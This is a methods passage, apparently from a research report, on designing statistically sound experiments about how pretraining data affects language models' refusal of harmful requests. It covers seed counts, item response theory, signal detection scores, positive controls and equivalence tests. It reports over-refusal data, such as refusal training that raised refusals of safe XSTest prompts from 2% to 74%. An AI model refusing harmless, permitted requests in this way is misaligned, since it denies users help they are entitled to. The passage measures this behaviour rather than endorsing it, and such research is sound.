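The experiment uses two kinds of pretraining data, three pretraining seeds for each, four amounts of safety data and three post-training seeds, so it needs six pretraining runs and 72 post-training runs. The pretraining runs would take about 120,000 H100 hours in total at the scale of Tice and colleagues' models, or about 30,000 at the scale of Sam and colleagues'.

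It is tempting to pretrain each version once and repeat only the post-training. Let $k$ be the number of pretraining runs for each kind of data, and $m$ the number of post-training runs on each resulting base model. If chance differences between runs have standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{post}}$, the variance they add to the gap is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2}{km}\right)$$

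Suppose the standard deviations between base models and between post-training runs are both 1 point. With nine post-training runs on a single base model of each kind, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With three runs on each of three base models of each kind, it falls to about 0.9 for the same amount of post-training. The single-model design also makes the gap look more precise than it is, because its repeated runs measure only the post-training part of the noise and would suggest a standard deviation of about 0.5.

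Pretraining runs that differ only in their seed can produce measurably different models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained two language models with the same configuration and different seeds. Their losses differed by 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.021. For another configuration, the difference between seeds was not significant.

### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

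The item response model that Stewart and colleagues used on HELM Safety also shows which prompts are most useful. The information that prompt $j$ gives about a model is

$$I_j = a_j^2 \, P_j (1 - P_j)$$

where $P_j$ is the model's chance of passing and $a_j$ is how sharply the prompt separates models. Among prompts with the same $a_j$, the best are those the model passes half the time.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* to shorten eight benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models. They estimated the properties of each prompt on three-quarters of the models and tested the shortened benchmarks on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. An adaptive test chose each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. With about ten prompts, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a set of harmless requests from OR-Bench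 with 18 to 34% less error than ten randomly chosen prompts did. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

These savings don't carry over directly to a study of pretraining. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues wanted to reproduce each benchmark's full score, which may be close to the ceiling. A researcher comparing two base models wants to detect a small gap and can usually run more than ten prompts, so the main benefit would come from replacing prompts that almost every model refuses.

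Researchers should choose prompts using models outside the experiment. Picking prompts that one of the compared models refused and the other answered would create a gap even if the two were equally cautious. Selection can also favor prompts that separated the models by chance. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models in half and picked the 25 prompts that best separated the first half, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical assumptions that discouraged extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

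The outside models should also resemble the ones under test. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn that difficulty and sharpness depend on the models used to estimate them. A prompt of middling difficulty for commercial assistants may be useless for research models with 1 billion parameters. The best choice might be a pilot model with the same post-training, though creating one could require another pretraining run.

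A statistical model can't replace harder prompts. On a set of 1,000 red-teaming prompts, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the statistical model stretching the top of the scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can be almost five units apart, but the second score depends on a single failure. The estimated abilities also ranked the models almost exactly as the plain scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

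#### What do the selected prompts measure?

Prompts can separate models for reasons unrelated to harmfulness. Developers may disagree about whether a request is acceptable, a judge may misread certain answers, or some models may have memorized a copyrighted text, as with the HarmBench items in the HELM audit. Selecting prompts only because they separate models would favor prompts of all these kinds.

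It could also favor prompts that measure a general readiness to refuse. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench's harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The scoring method may matter too. AdvBench was more closely related to a benchmark of health questions than the researchers' label "harm refusal" suggests. Both benchmarks were scored by phrase matching, which could explain some of the connection.

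One safeguard is to decide how harmful the requests are before seeing how models respond. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used 300 requests on ten topics, written or selected at five levels of harm, with twice as many at the middle level as at any other. Model disagreement then has no influence on which requests count as harmful, though the middle level may not be difficult for models. Researchers who select prompts by disagreement can have people check that the prompts are harmful, and can also report results on a random sample of the original benchmark.

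### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

Researchers can pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words, to test whether a model recognizes harm better or is just more ready to refuse in general. The harmless request also has to be hard to distinguish from a harmful one. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse harmless prompts that openly ask about protection, such as how to prevent an attack. Its 200 new pairs instead use ambiguous, educational or fictional framing, which produces over-refusal rates of about 18 to 20%.

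Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily overall.

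Data from *Safety for Whom?* show why this matters. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions, then tested it on 1,539 harmful prompts and 1,539 harmless counterparts from a separate source. The table compares training with and without harmless examples close to the boundary. The last two columns are calculated from their results using the formulas above.

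| Training data | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 91.88 | 32.94 | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| Refusals plus harmless boundary examples | 87.72 | 4.16 | 2.89 | 0.29 |

A test with only harmful requests would have ranked the second model lower, although that model separated the two kinds of request much better. In another experiment, refusal training cut the average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it also raised refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%. These experiments changed post-training and used one seed, so they show how to score a pretraining experiment but not what its results would be.

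The system prompt can also change refusal rates without improving a model's judgment. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering (average response bias $c$ of 0.30 versus 0.55, where lower means readier to refuse). The effects on discriminability, $d'$, were smaller and less consistent. These results are another reason to give every model the same system prompt.

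Even $d'$ treats every reply other than a refusal as an answer, but about a third of the responses in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study asked for clarification, according to their automated judge. A researcher can avoid counting such replies as failures by including in $H$ every reply to a harmful request that gives no harmful help. The researcher should still report the harmful response rate and the over-refusal rate separately, because readers can't decide from one summary number how much over-refusal is acceptable in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

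### Planting a difference the test should find

A positive control is a case in which the researcher already knows there is something to detect. The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains why one is useful in its guidance on choosing control groups for clinical trials. Two drugs may produce similar results in a trial because both worked or because neither did. The FDA calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one "assay sensitivity". A trial without it can't show that the drugs are equally good.

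For a pretraining study, the control could be an extra model whose pretraining data contains many refusal dialogues. It would go through the same post-training and answer the same prompts as the other models. If the test detects the effect of these dialogues but not that of the intervention, the intervention probably has a smaller effect on refusal. If the test detects neither, the null result is almost no evidence about the intervention.

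The planted difference shouldn't be much larger than the effect of interest. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026), a forecasting study, added artificial signals of four sizes to its data. The analysis detected the largest, at 2 points per standard deviation, but not those at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the study had added only the largest signal, the method would have looked more sensitive than it was. A pretraining study can likewise plant different amounts of text and find the smallest amount that makes a visible difference.

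An experiment can pass its positive control and still have too little data for the main comparison. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) studied emotional responses to audio and found no effect in individual participants, although its controls had worked. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

The control must also be similar in kind to the intervention, because a test that detects the effect of refusal dialogues may still miss the effect of stories about well-behaved AI systems. A second control using toxic text, such as the 4chan posts in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment, would check whether the test can detect another kind of effect. No control can show that the test would detect an effect produced by an unknown mechanism.

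The extra models, with three seeds at each of three doses, would add about 180,000 H100 hours at the scale of Tice and colleagues' models. Adding the text to a partly trained model, as Lu and colleagues did, takes far less compute but tests only the effect of late additions. A check for false alarms also takes less compute, because it uses models that the experiment already requires. Base models trained on the same data from different seeds should rarely appear to differ by as much as the intervention's claimed effect.

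### Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

An equivalence test is used to check whether a difference is smaller than a margin the researcher chose beforehand. Researchers start by assuming that the models differ by at least that margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the models pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

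Suppose two assistants answer the same 2,000 harmful requests, and the researcher will ignore differences smaller than 2 points. The assistant with the intervention refuses 130 requests that the other answers, and the other refuses 110 that it answers. They disagree on 240 requests, or 12%. The difference $d$ and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{130 - 110}{2000} = 0.010, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 - 0.010^2}{2000}} \approx 0.0077$$

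The 90% confidence interval is $0.010 \pm 1.645 \times 0.0077$, or about −0.3 to 2.3 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends beyond 2 points, so the assistants fail the equivalence test. There are too few data to establish either a difference or equivalence.

With 8,000 prompts and the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the assistants pass the equivalence test even though the difference is statistically significant. The same thing happened in Gringras's study, where two scaffolds had 0.8-point effects that were significant but fell within the 2-point margin he had registered in advance.

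#### How many prompts?

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test. If the two models disagree on a share $p_d$ of the prompts and the margin is $m$, the number of prompts is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

With a margin of 2 points and models that disagree on 12% of prompts, this gives 1,855 prompts. If each model answered a different set, Singh's estimate would be 7,722. Singh intends these numbers to give an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal. They give only about 60%, because chance can push the estimate too far in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the requirements to about 2,570 and 10,700 prompts. If the true difference is 1 point, the test needs about 7,400 paired prompts.

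The 12% is the median disagreement between compressed models and their originals in Singh's collection, measured mostly on tests of ability. Assistants built from differently pretrained base models may disagree more often, and the number of prompts needed rises in proportion to the disagreement rate.

Two assistants can also have the same refusal rate while refusing different requests. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of them the models got different questions right. A pretraining study should therefore report how often the assistants disagree on individual requests, as well as the difference in their rates. Some disagreement is due to chance, so the useful baseline is the disagreement between two models trained on the same data from different seeds.

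#### Choosing the margin

The margin determines how much models can differ and still count as equivalent, so it needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points for a group of eight similar models because the gap to another group was 30 to 48 points. That may suit a comparison of accuracy, but it would be far too wide for refusal rates near 100%. Even with a margin of 2 points, a model could go from 1% harmful responses to 2.9% and still pass. A margin of 0.3 points would be more meaningful, but it would require about 14,300 prompts if the models disagreed on 1.5% of them.

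A small change to the margin can change whether two models count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, all ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 in loss, but only five were with a margin of 0.02. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results. Singh audited 16 claims of equivalence, and none had a margin fixed in advance. A researcher who did not fix one can still report the smallest margin at which the data would support equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a figure as a bound on the possible difference, not as proof of equivalence.

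To check only whether the intervention makes behavior worse, a researcher can run a one-sided test on each half of the matched pairs. The intervention passes if neither harmful answers nor over-refusals rise by more than the margin set for each. Improvements of any size are acceptable.

These prompt counts don't allow for variation between training runs. Suppose a researcher pretrains three models on each kind of data, and refusal rates among models trained on the same kind have a standard deviation of 1 point. The 90% confidence interval for the gap between the two kinds then extends about 1.7 points to either side of the estimate, even with unlimited prompts. They could pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin only if the observed gap were below about 0.3 points. With five models on each kind, the gap could be as large as 0.8 points.
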